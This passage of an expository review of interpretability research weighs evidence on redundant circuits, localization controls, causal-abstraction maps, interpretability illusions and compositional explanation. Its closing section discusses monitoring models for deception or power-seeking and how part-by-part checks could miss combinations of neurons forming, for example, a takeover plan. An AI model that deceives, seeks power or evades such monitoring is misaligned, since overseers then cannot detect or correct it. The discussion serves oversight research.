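Whole circuits may also be redundant. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) challenged the assumption that each behaviour of a language model has one circuit, or nearly one. They worked mainly with GPT-2 on the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". Each circuit was a set of connections between components, and it had to work with every other connection set to zero.

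After finding one circuit, Chen and colleagues searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. Chen and colleagues found similarly small overlaps on other standard tasks. They argue that these circuits differ from backup heads, which take over after damage, because the alternative circuits are already active in normal operation.

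Their own figures suggest a more complicated picture. If the second circuit were an independent copy, the model should manage without the first. But when they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, which is about what guessing would give, although the remaining network still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the rest of the network interferes with the second circuit when it isn't switched off. (The search also favoured circuits whose removal would break the task.)

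Their largest comparison gives more evidence of a shared core. They ran the search 20 times, and the resulting circuits, with about 930 connections each, had 11 in common. Twenty random selections of that size from GPT-2's roughly 32,500 connections would almost certainly have none in common. Those 11 connections alone were enough for the model to choose the right name over 90% of the time. Most of the other connections in each circuit therefore contribute little to accuracy, and the low overlap partly reflects differences among these connections.

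Chen and colleagues reduced the core further, to three connections that got 86.7% of cases right. The connections run from the input to the first MLP block, then to one attention head in the eleventh layer, then to the output. Wang and colleagues had earlier classified this head as one that lowers the scores of names it attends to. In the three-connection circuit, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it must attend equally to every position. "John" occurs twice in the sentence and "Mary" once, so the head probably lowers the score of "John" more, leaving "Mary" ahead. If so, this circuit succeeds by a crude form of counting. The full model may not rely on this circuit, even though it works in isolation.

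In the full model, removing any one of the three connections in this chain left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. Cutting one link in a chain already stops everything that flows along it, so the connections can't be spare copies of one another. The extra damage from a second cut must involve other connections of the same components. Accuracy of 31% is also well below guessing, so the second cut made the model favour the wrong name rather than just deleting a function.

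The number of circuits also depends on what the researcher requires them to do. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three core connections, they found no good circuit for the whole task, but they found good ones when they treated sentences that name the recipient first and sentences that name the recipient second as separate tasks. In another test, with a different search method, they compared circuits that only had to pick the right name with circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The least similar pair overlapped by 6% under the first requirement and 34% under the second. Evidently, circuits can differ more when they have to reproduce less of the model's behavior. Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that, under certain assumptions about linearity, alternative circuits with little overlap exist.

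### Controls for an apparent location

Finding that a few components account for most of an effect doesn't establish where a function is located unless other components do clearly worse. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) examines how easily this comparison can mislead. The experiments gave language models multiple-choice questions with a hint that named a wrong option, such as a statement that an expert had chosen it. The hint often changed the answer, and the experiments tested whether the model's later explanation of its answer also used the hint.

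In early work on Qwen3-1.7B with 35 questions, 24 of the model's 476 components recovered 91% of the hint's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kind in the same layers. This apparent localisation depended on measuring the output at a single position. Measuring it over the whole sequence lowered the ratio to 1.28, and one random component reproduced 104% of the full effect. For the explanation, the ratio was initially 2.42 but fell to 1.85 on a separate set of questions, below the threshold of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had set beforehand.

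Some components matter for producing almost any fluent text, so changing them will affect nearly every measurement. Eftekharizadeh concludes that when the real signal is weak, a control that ignores this general importance will "manufacture an apparent localization". The experiment's random components matched the selected ones only in layer and kind, so they didn't fully control for general importance, as this conclusion requires. The figures also come from preliminary work on one small model. They give good reason to distrust weak controls, but they don't show how often published locations are wrong.

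Directions need a different control. In Llama 3.2 3B, Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that recovered which option the hint had named, with an R² of 0.95. Erasing the relevant direction affected the explanation more than erasing a random direction that matched the general shape of the activations. But directions fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61–76% of the same effect, so most of it could have come from the fitting procedure rather than the option named. The effect was also small, about 0.28% of the effect of changing the hint itself. The scrambled-label control is imperfect because scrambling also changed which options were compared in the training data.

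The size of the intervention matters too. In a fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, replacing the state along the fitted direction passed the planned test against both controls, which used scrambled and random directions. A later check found that the edits along the fitted direction had been roughly three times as large as those along the scrambled directions and twelve times as large as those along the random ones. All the directions had the same length, but the activations varied more along the fitted one.

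### What would support a claim of non-locality

The first step is to check whether another choice of parts would make the function local. The eight values in the 128-unit example are spread over every neuron, but each can be read along a single direction. If directions count as parts, researchers should call a function non-local only after a search for a suitable direction, such as distributed alignment search, has failed.

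The next step is to remove parts in groups as well as singly, including the groups whose removal does the most damage. Each removal should be tested both with later components free to react and with them held fixed. The experimenter should also remove every candidate part and then restore them one at a time. If the parts are copies, restoring one brings back the whole function. If they are jointly needed, the function returns only when all of them are restored. If the code is spread thinly across the parts, performance improves gradually as more of them return.

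A rank test can then measure how many dimensions the restored function needs, preferably using patterns chosen for their effect on the output. The test is most informative when it covers one function at a time, because the rank for a whole layer also counts unrelated functions. A high rank for a single narrow function that no part or direction restores alone would be much better evidence of distributed computation than a high rank for a whole layer.

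Each of these results needs comparison groups that match the selected parts in layer, kind, general importance and size of edit. Experimenters should choose the parts using one set of inputs and test them on another. They should also report results separately for each kind of input and compare the model's full set of output probabilities, because averages and narrow success measures can hide what a part does.

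Oskin's rank test needs only activations and weights, so it can be run on a conventional transformer. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons are nearly enough for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Running the test on this task would show whether those neurons are mostly copies of a few detectors or hold many different pieces of the computation.

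## Whether a whole-state explanation can be false

Even if experiments show that a function needs many units jointly, a researcher can still be wrong about what those units represent. Such mistakes are harder to expose than mistakes about a single neuron. If a researcher claims that a neuron detects curves, a picture of a curve that doesn't activate it is evidence against the claim. But a researcher who claims that a layer's whole state encodes a variable can respond to a failed test by trying another way of reading the state. The main objection to non-local explanation is that a researcher with enough freedom to choose how to read a state could read any state as anything.

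### A rock that runs a program

Philosophers first raised this objection about ordinary physical objects. An early theory of computation held that a physical system runs a program if its states can be matched to the program's states so that both change in step. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that this condition is far too easy to meet.

Suppose a program alternates between states A and B, and a rock in the sun warms from 20 to 21, 22 and then 23 degrees. If we label 20 and 22 degrees "A" and 21 and 23 degrees "B", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just like the program. With other labels it goes through A, A, B, B, or any other sequence of four steps, so the match with the program comes entirely from our choice of labels.

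David Chalmers replied that the system's causal structure must match too. If the program has a button that keeps it in state A, there must be a way to keep the rock in the states labelled "A". He also required each component of the program's state to correspond to a separate physical part, with the same causal relations among the parts as among the components.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) develop this idea using causal abstraction. An interchange intervention checks what would happen if one variable had a different value. The labelled rock would fail this check, so causal abstraction might seem to avoid the objection.

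### Every algorithm in one network

It isn't safe if researchers can use any alignment map they like. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a network implements *every* algorithm for the task it solves, provided that the map may be any reversible function and five assumptions hold:

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as texts and digital images do.
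2. Different inputs lead to different states in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some state that produces it.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to fit the algorithm, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption, if one ignores rounding.

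The proof works by building a map that contains the algorithm's answers. Take a network that reports whether two on/off units differ. Suppose someone claims that it first works out *V*, whether both units are on, and then answers "differ" if at least one unit is on and *V* is false. Only four states ever occur, and the map can give each one a code that consists of the same number twice:

| First unit | Second unit | Code | Network's answer |
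|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | (1, 1) | Same |
| Off | On | (2, 2) | Differ |
| On | Off | (3, 3) | Differ |
| On | On | (4, 4) | Same |

Each number identifies the input, so each is enough to work out *V*. If the first number stands for *V* and we copy it from a source where both units are off into a base where both are on, the result is (1, 4), a code that no input produces. The algorithm's answer should now be "differ", because at least one unit is on and *V* is false. The map's designer therefore assigns (1, 4) to an unused state for which the network happens to answer "differ". There are 12 mixed codes like this one. Once the designer has assigned a suitable state to each, the interchange-intervention accuracy is 100% over all 16 pairs of base and source.

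The same method works for other algorithms. Let *V* be whether at least one unit is on, and let the answer be "differ" if *V* is true and the units aren't both on. The same swap should now produce "same", so the designer assigns (1, 4) to a different state. The general proof repeats this step layer by layer. There are always unused states left, because the inputs and swaps produce only countably many codes (they could be numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on), while each output has uncountably many states.

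This result is stronger than Putnam's because the network passes Chalmers's test, at least for swaps between real inputs. Every swap has the effect the algorithm predicts, but only because the designer used those predictions to build the map.

### Algorithms in networks that can't do the task

The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could find such a map from a limited number of examples. To test this in practice, Sutter and colleagues tried three kinds of map. Identity maps use individual neurons, linear maps rotate the activation space as distributed alignment search does, and non-linear maps use a reversible neural network, which can make complicated changes to the state that the experimenter can undo exactly.

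The first test used the hierarchical equality task, in which a network judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. The network solved it more than 99% of the time. The identity maps generally did worst. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original experiment, but with non-linear maps it was close to perfect in every layer. So the evidence about where the variables are depended on the kind of map. The most complex maps even reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

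For one algorithm, whose only variable was the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed around 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues think their reversible network was too small, since the state seems to contain the information. Geiger and colleagues cite this difficulty as a sign that the maps are hard to learn, but it was an exception.

The second task was to pick the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm had a single variable for the order of the names, and the models were Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only those with 160 and 410 million learned the task. Non-linear maps nevertheless aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and accuracy was 100% for models with random weights. (It was somewhat lower for the small models after full training.)

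The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was almost perfect at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance. A model that can't pick the right name can't be using this algorithm to pick it, so the maps must have supplied much of the computation.

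### What could rule such maps out

One remedy is to run the same search on a network with random weights, as Heap and colleagues recommend for sparse autoencoders. The eight-layer map would have failed this test because it was almost perfect even before training, while linear maps pass because they do much better on the trained model. However, the test is reliable only if false explanations are as easy to fit to a random network as to a trained one. A trained network has directions that reliably change its output in specific ways, such as from singular to plural, and a false explanation may depend on them.

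Another remedy is to test the map on new inputs. The map in the proof is essentially a lookup table, so it can't handle inputs that aren't in the table. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. But their maps generalised to new examples with the same names, so passing this test means little unless the new inputs differ from the training inputs in ways that matter.

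Geiger and colleagues base their reply on generalisation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm if a map gives perfect control over the network in the algorithm's terms, but they don't think every such algorithm is a good explanation of the network.

Two circuits for hierarchical equality illustrate the problem. The first compares the objects in each pair, then compares the two results. The second compares the first pair but doesn't use the result, and works out the final answer from all four objects in one step. No part of the second circuit compares the second pair. Yet its two intermediate values determine whether the second pair matches, because the answer is "true" exactly when both pairs match or neither does. A reversible map can therefore turn the second circuit into the first, but the interventions become strange. To set "the first pair matches" to true, an experimenter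 has to fix the value of one part of the second circuit and rewire another part so that it compares only the second pair.

If we attribute the first algorithm to a system, we can predict how it will handle new cases. Suppose a child has learned the task with pictures of shapes and faces, and then sees arrows. A child who compares the pairs separately should only need to recognise whether two arrows match, while a child who had only memorised answers for whole sets of four pictures would probably fail. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle changed versions of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency.

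Requiring an explanation to generalise to new inputs excludes algorithms that fit past behaviour but don't help to predict anything else. This test assumes that researchers know which new inputs belong to the task, though Geiger and colleagues point out that most tasks are only vaguely defined. A correct explanation could also fail the test if the network uses a variable for only a narrow range of inputs, because an accurate map will stop working outside that range.

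Researchers could also add conditions on what the network's states represent. Geiger and colleagues discuss three: a part of the system must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. The second condition excludes a neuron that tracks gender without affecting anything, but it doesn't obviously exclude the codes in the proof, where swapping the number for *V* changes the output as it should.

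The third condition is harder to apply than it looks, because whether a network misrepresents something depends on which algorithm is used to explain it. Suppose a network treats two different objects as a match and therefore answers wrongly. The network misrepresents the objects if it is explained by a simple matching algorithm, but a more complicated algorithm with this error built in would fit it perfectly and involve no misrepresentation. A researcher who says the network misrepresents the objects must already have a reason to prefer the simpler algorithm, such as better predictions about new cases. So this condition probably can't replace generalisation as a test.

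The most common remedy is to restrict the map, usually to rotations. This excludes the lookup table but assumes that the network stores its variables along directions, and some small recurrent networks store sequences non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, but this only modestly supports the restriction because most searches have used linear maps.

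Sutter and colleagues call this problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. A restricted map may miss real variables, but an unrestricted one will find any variable researchers look for, and there is no principled way to decide how much to restrict it. Researchers had the same argument about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. They proposed penalising complex probes and checking how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, but they never agreed on a solution.

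### Effects through an inactive pathway

Even a rotation can appear to reveal a variable that the network doesn't have. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues explained how this happens and called it an "interpretability illusion". The illusion requires one direction that differs between inputs but doesn't affect the output, and another that would change the output but is normally inactive.

Suppose *x* is 1 when a feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer uses *x*. Suppose also that *y* is 0 on every input, although the output of later layers would change if *y* were 1. The feature is absent in the base input and present in the source input.

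| Swapped | *x* | *y* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | Unchanged |
| *x* | 1 | 0 | Unchanged |
| *y* | −1 | 0 | Unchanged |
| The diagonal, (*x* + *y*)/√2 | 0 | 1 | Changed |

The diagonal's value is −0.71 on the base and 0.71 on the source. Replacing the base value with the source value adds 1 to both coordinates, which activates *y*. The network uses neither coordinate in normal operation, but an experimenter who tested only the diagonal would conclude that the diagonal holds the feature and that the network uses it.

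Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that an intervention can involve directions that later layers don't use without being misleading. (Geiger is an author of both papers.) A network might itself write a variable along the diagonal, so that the normal states are (−0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), even though later layers use only *y*. Swapping the diagonal would again change both coordinates, but here the explanation would be right. They also argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating interventions, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on how one defines causation.

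In this example, ordinary activations are enough to tell the two cases apart, because *y* varies between inputs when the variable is real and stays at 0 when it isn't. Researchers should therefore check whether an intervention produces a state that doesn't normally occur.

### A carry that the model may not use

That check can miss a related problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a false variable can also combine two directions that are both active in normal operation. One direction separates the inputs by some feature, and the other changes the output for unrelated reasons. A map that links them makes the feature appear to control the output.

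They first tested a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". In Pythia-1b, they found a linear map that made the rule appear to hold. Swapping the supposed variable between sentences about a man and a woman changed whether the verb was singular or plural. The map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, since it rotated the whole state and then applied another linear transformation to just two coordinates.

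They prove that a linear map of this kind exists if the two directions aren't parallel and

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}} > \frac{\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}}$$

This condition follows from two requirements on swaps. Suppose a swap moves the state along the output direction by *k* times the difference between the two inputs on the feature direction. Inputs that differ in the feature are at least 2$\delta_{\text{disc}}$ apart. A swap between them must take a state from as far as $\varepsilon_{\max}$ on one side of zero to beyond the threshold $\delta_{\text{steer}}$ on the other, which sets a minimum for *k*. Inputs with the same feature value can also differ, by up to $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$. A swap between those shouldn't change the output, so it must move the state by less than $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$, the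 smallest distance between a state and the threshold on its side, and this limits how large *k* can be.

For example, let the inputs form two groups on the feature direction, one between −1.05 and −0.95 and the other between 0.95 and 1.05. Let every state be at −1.5 on the output direction, with thresholds at −1 and 1. Then any *k* between about 1.3 and 5 works. The condition is easy to meet when the groups are tight and well separated, and it doesn't require the network to connect the two directions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also prove a version for rotations, under stricter assumptions.

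The gender-rule result is mostly a demonstration, since nobody would seriously propose that rule. The second case is more worrying because researchers had seriously proposed its variable, the carry in two-digit addition. Rotations had reached only 65% accuracy for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map yielded a variable that controlled the answer. Swapping it could change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, as the algorithm predicts.

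But removing the two-dimensional subspace the map had found only reduced the model's addition accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at about 99.1%. The model evidently doesn't need this subspace to add, though it might still use the subspace and have a copy elsewhere.

Two other findings make it more likely that the variable is false. Sutter, Yao and colleagues could use the same carry information to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would not do. The positions of the states were also suspicious. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region where the model favours plural verbs. By contrast, problems with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal of the two-dimensional space, while the answer changed along the other. Together, these findings are fairly good evidence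 that the map linked unrelated directions, but they concern one variable in one layer, and the model may represent a carry elsewhere.

### Several explanations that pass

Even without such spurious links, the usual tests may not identify a single explanation. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations that passed these tests. Several algorithms could fit the same network, and the same algorithm could fit different subspaces of it. Because the search was exhaustive, the result can't be due to a method stopping at an unusual solution. It is less clear how common the problem is in large networks, where nobody can try every candidate.

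Finding one algorithm in two subspaces isn't necessarily a problem, since the network may have copied the computation. The researcher would then be right about the algorithm but wrong to claim that it has only one location. Finding two algorithms in one network is more serious. In the example with the codes, the two algorithms predict different results for the same swap of *V*, yet neither ever fails, because each has its own map and "swap *V*" refers to a different physical change under each map.

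A whole-state explanation can therefore be false only if the researcher commits to more than the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. A stricter definition, *constructive* abstraction, also assigns each of those variables its own separate block of the network's variables. If researchers specify the blocks, or at least the permitted kinds of map, before the test, they can be wrong about them. The claim that a rotation could isolate Llama's carry was specific enough to be false, and the 65% result is evidence against it.

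## Whether explanations of parts add up to an explanation of the whole

A researcher who avoids all these mistakes will still usually have a correct account of only something small, such as one component or the model's answer to one prompt. Most interpretability research proceeds this way, in the hope that the small accounts will eventually combine into an explanation of the whole network. Whether they do depends on both the network and how researchers produced the accounts.

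### A decomposition that explains nothing

Bushnaq and colleagues, who split a network's weights into pieces, illustrate the problem with a useless decomposition. For each training input, its designer makes up a separate piece of weights that gives exactly the network's output on that input, and marks it as needed only for that input. One last piece, which no input needs, makes the total equal the original weights. A single piece then reproduces each training output, so each explanation is very short. But the designer never had to look at how the network works, and the pieces are no help with any other input.

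A network with a single weight of 2 doubles its input. A designer splits that weight into three pieces: 2 for the input 1, 2 for the input 3, and −2 to make the total 2. Each of the first two pieces alone gives the right output for its input. Used together, they make a weight of 4, so the network outputs 4 and 12 instead of 2 and 6.

The aggregation condition excludes such cases. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the sets of pieces that explain the outputs on $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let $f(x \mid S)$ be the output on *x* when only the pieces in *S* remain. Then the union of the two sets must still compute both outputs:

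$$f(x_1 \mid S_1) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x_2 \mid S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2)$$

A network that computes 2*a* + 5*b* can meet the condition. The piece containing the 2 is enough to explain inputs where only *a* is present, and the piece containing the 5 is enough where only *b* is. Both pieces can be kept together because neither changes the output when its variable is absent. If a decomposition of a language model met the condition, researchers could merge explanations of single inputs into an account of a narrow skill, such as closing brackets, and then merge the accounts of many skills.

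This is why Bushnaq and colleagues test their pieces by removing the unneeded ones in many combinations, including combinations chosen to do damage. But they don't know how much damage to tolerate. Suppose 10,000 unneeded pieces each shift the score of some word by 0.001, up or down at random. Removing all of them typically changes the score by about 0.1, because most of the shifts cancel. An adversary who removes only the pieces that push the score up lowers it by about 5. This decomposition would fail a test of complete robustness, even though the unneeded pieces only add noise. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to the removals that researchers might realistically make, on the inputs they care about.

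Merging explanations may not require worst-case robustness. A merge adds pieces because they help explain other inputs, while an adversary chooses pieces for the damage they do, so merging should usually disrupt the output less. Researchers could test this by merging the sets for two inputs, then ten, then a thousand, and measuring how much the outputs change.

### Why an attribution graph covers one prompt

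In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, a widely used way to explain single answers, in *Circuit Tracing*. They first build a replacement model, where a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, stands in for the MLP blocks. For a chosen prompt, they then hold the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values they had on that prompt. This makes the connections between features linear, so the influence of a feature *s* on a later feature *t* is simply

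$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{st}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of *s* and $w_{st}$ is the strength of the connection. The graph shows the influences that matter for the answer.

A feature's activation and the strength of its connections both depend on the prompt. A feature that is inactive on a prompt has no influence there and doesn't appear in the graph, even if it might matter on other prompts. The connection strengths can include routes through attention heads, which would attend to different words on another prompt. A graph for one question about a state capital therefore doesn't establish how the model answers another.

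An obvious way to get a general account is to ignore the activations and list the connection strengths between all pairs of features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the hope of reading a network like a computer program, with the weights as parts that stay the same in every context. But in superposition, features share dimensions, so the weights also contain connections that exist only because the features' directions overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider these *interference weights* a central obstacle to moving from attribution graphs of single examples to an analysis of the whole model. They studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid these weights.

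The pentagon of features from A to E shows the difficulty. Suppose one layer writes these five features into two dimensions, and the next layer has a detector for each feature that reads along the same direction. Of the 25 connections from features to detectors, the five that link a feature to its own detector are useful and have a strength of 1. Ten of the others have a strength of 0.31 and ten have a strength of −0.81. Someone who read only the weights might conclude that, besides activating its own detector, A mainly serves to suppress the detectors for C and D. Yet if each detector outputs zero for readings up to 0.31, an attribution graph for a prompt that contains only A has a single connection, from A to its detector.

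To separate the useful connections from the rest, researchers could estimate how much each affects the function that the model computes, or remove them one at a time and measure the loss. Most interference weights should then turn out to be unimportant, but researchers can't simply leave them out of the explanation. When A and C are both active, the two weak connections to B's detector add up to 0.62 and switch it on, although B is absent. Those connections do nothing on a prompt with A alone or C alone, so no collection of graphs for single-feature prompts would reveal this effect.

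A graph can also be inaccurate even for the prompt it was built from. Bushnaq and colleagues draw similar graphs for their pieces of weights. They measure influence by slopes, and warn that this underestimates the influence of anything that acts through a saturated attention head. Suppose a head chooses between two words, and an earlier component gives one of them a 7-point lead in attention score, so that word receives 99.9% of the attention. The slope there is so small that the estimated effect of the lead is less than one percentage point, but removing the component would cut the word's share to 50%.

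### One circuit for several mechanisms

Circuits for whole tasks seem to avoid the limits of single prompts. The usual methods score each connection *e* on every example in a dataset, average the scores, and keep the connections that rank highest:

$$s(e) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s(e; x_i)$$

A connection's average score is meaningful if the model handles all the examples in the same way. If the model uses one mechanism for half of them and another for the rest, a connection that scores 1 on the first half and 0 on the second averages 0.5, and so does its counterpart in the other mechanism. Both may end up in the circuit, although no example uses both. A connection that helps on one half and hurts equally on the other averages zero, so it may be left out of the circuit however important it is.

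Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by mixing tasks. One pair was addition and entity binding, where the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C and must say what box D contains. They found circuits in Llama 3.1 8B for each task and for an equal mixture of the two, each containing 5% of the model's connections. The table shows the circuits' faithfulness, where 1 is ideal.

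| Circuit found on | Addition | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit can perform the other's task, so the model evidently uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. The mixed circuit performs both at least as well as the single-task circuits. It shares 28% of its connections with both of them, 15% with only the addition circuit and 55% with only the entity-binding circuit. A researcher who didn't know that the data were mixed would see a high score and might look for a single algorithm that the circuit implements.

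This complicates the aggregation condition. The mixed circuit still computes the outputs for both tasks, much as a union of explanations should. Passing such a test means that the explanations can coexist, but they may still describe unrelated mechanisms.

The same thing can happen within a task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks, changing wording, complexity or subject matter, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, the circuit for each variant also worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. For entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object listed had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

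A circuit's failure to transfer doesn't prove that there are two mechanisms. Chen, Jin and colleagues found, for the task with Mary and John, that a model can contain several circuits that each suffice, so the search may have picked one that happens not to cover the other variant. But this can't fully explain the differences between the entity-binding circuits, which changed too regularly with position. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60–76% of their combined connections, and the overlap fell steadily to 41% for the first and eighth positions.

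Rai and colleagues propose clustering examples whose connections have similar scores, then finding one circuit for each cluster. They sensibly treat the clusters as hypotheses, because any error in the scores also affects the clustering. The method also needs a rule for when to stop dividing, because with one cluster per example, researchers would again have a separate explanation for every input.

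### When faithful accounts recover the whole

A general rule would have to weigh how well an explanation fits against how long it is. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes one using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things combine. The paper separates a model's *syntax*, which is its components and the wiring between them, from its *semantics*, which is what the components compute. An explanation is compositional if the meaning of the whole follows from the meanings of the parts and how they fit together.

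Their condition for faithfulness applies to each component separately. In simplified notation, let *E*(*f*) be the explanation of a component *f*, and let *R* be a procedure that rebuilds a component from its explanation. Then every component must satisfy

$$d\big(f,\; R(E(f))\big) \leq \varepsilon$$

where *d* measures the difference between two components and ε is the tolerance. "This is a mathematical function" is a true description of any component, but it fails the condition because nobody could rebuild the component from it. If the tolerance is zero, the guarantee is simple. Replacing every component by its rebuilt version and keeping the wiring gives back the same network, so the explanations of the parts recover the behaviour of the whole.

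With any larger tolerance, the recovery is approximate, and small errors can grow. Suppose that ten components act in a row and each rebuilt component adds an error of up to 0.01. If every component doubles any error in its input, the final output could be off by about 10. If every component halves it, the final error stays below 0.02. So a researcher who has checked each part also has to know how the network amplifies errors. The choice of *d* also matters, since a component's explanation may be accurate on ordinary text and fail on unusual inputs.

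Many explanations can meet the condition, and Gauderis and colleagues prefer the one with the shortest description. Its length has three parts:

$$L = L(\text{wiring}) + \sum_f L(f) + L_{\text{int}}$$

The sum measures how much description is needed to specify what each kind of component computes, and $L_{\text{int}}$ measures how much is needed to relate those computations to concepts that people have. The paper proves that *L* is never less than the length of the shortest possible description of the explanation, so reducing *L* lowers an upper bound on how complicated the explanation has to be.

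The odd-number property shows how much a good decomposition can shorten a description. Treated as a single component with 20 on/off inputs, the property needs a table of 1,048,576 one-bit entries. But 19 copies of the "they differ" component can also compute it. The first copy compares two units, and each later copy compares the previous result with one more unit. The table for "they differ" has only four one-bit entries and needs describing only once. Each copy has two inputs, and 6 bits are enough to specify each input's source, so the wiring takes 19 × 2 × 6 = 228 bits. Adding the 4 bits for the table brings the full description to 232 bits.

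So explanations of the parts can add up to an explanation of the whole even for this property, as long as they include how the parts are connected. The reader still has to notice that the chain detects odd numbers, because that isn't in the explanation of any single link.

Some functions can't be described much more briefly than by listing all their outputs. For example, almost all tables with a million random entries have no description much shorter than the table. Gauderis and colleagues cite a theorem that deep networks of manageable size can approximate functions built from many simple steps, including everything a computer can calculate efficiently. They therefore expect the wiring to grow polynomially rather than exponentially, though this could still leave far more wiring than anyone can read.

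A shorter decomposition can also be harder to understand. By their *parsimony criterion*, a new decomposition improves the explanation only if it saves at least as much on components and wiring as it adds to $L_{\text{int}}$. This is reasonable, but $L_{\text{int}}$ depends on the reader, and researchers know little about how to measure it. Bushnaq and colleagues have a similar problem with their objective. They minimise the description of the weights that the network uses on an input, which is only a proxy for the description of the computation, and they have no general measure of how simple a piece is.

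### Checking a model for danger part by part

Whether explanations of parts add up matters most for a plan that many people hope will make AI systems safer. Developers would catalogue everything a model represents, check each item, and watch or remove the dangerous ones. Hyperdimensional describes a future in which developers could switch off the parts of a model responsible for cheating and deceiving, and monitor the model with a near-perfect "brain scan" while it works. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees a need for this because training could produce an inclination to deceive or to seek power, but the debate about that risk rests on vague theoretical arguments since nobody can observe such thoughts in a model.

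To explain the whole network, a catalogue of its parts would have to be complete, and nobody knows how to tell when it is. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) reports that when Anthropic found millions of features in its Claude Sonnet model in 2024, the researchers wrote that they had no estimate of how many there were and didn't know how they would tell when they had found them all. Finding the rest might have taken more computing power than training the model. The labels would also have to be accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a feature labelled "God" that might also respond to any awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection. The catalogue would also leave out any tendency that doesn't correspond to a part, such as the chess program's early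 queen moves.

Neel Nanda's objection, from October 2026, applies even if the catalogue is complete and every label is right. In his deliberately silly example, as Hindustan Times reports it, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. The pentagon shows a similar effect on a small scale. An inspector looking for B would find nothing wrong with A or C alone, but A and C together switch on B's detector.

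Checking combinations of neurons soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs. At a million checks per second, checking every pair would take 13 hours, and checking every triple would take about 150 years. Most neurons presumably don't interact in any important way, so someone who understood how the neurons are connected could skip nearly all of these combinations. But the explanation would then come mostly from knowing the connections rather than from the descriptions of individual neurons.

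Nick Cammarata's essay partly answers Nanda's objection, though it was published earlier. In passages that thezvi quotes, he extends his crossword comparison to argue that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most, because each part understood makes others easier to understand. He also doubts that "deception" is the right thing to search for, because the building blocks of deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure that matters for safety, and researchers would have to look at them to learn what it is.

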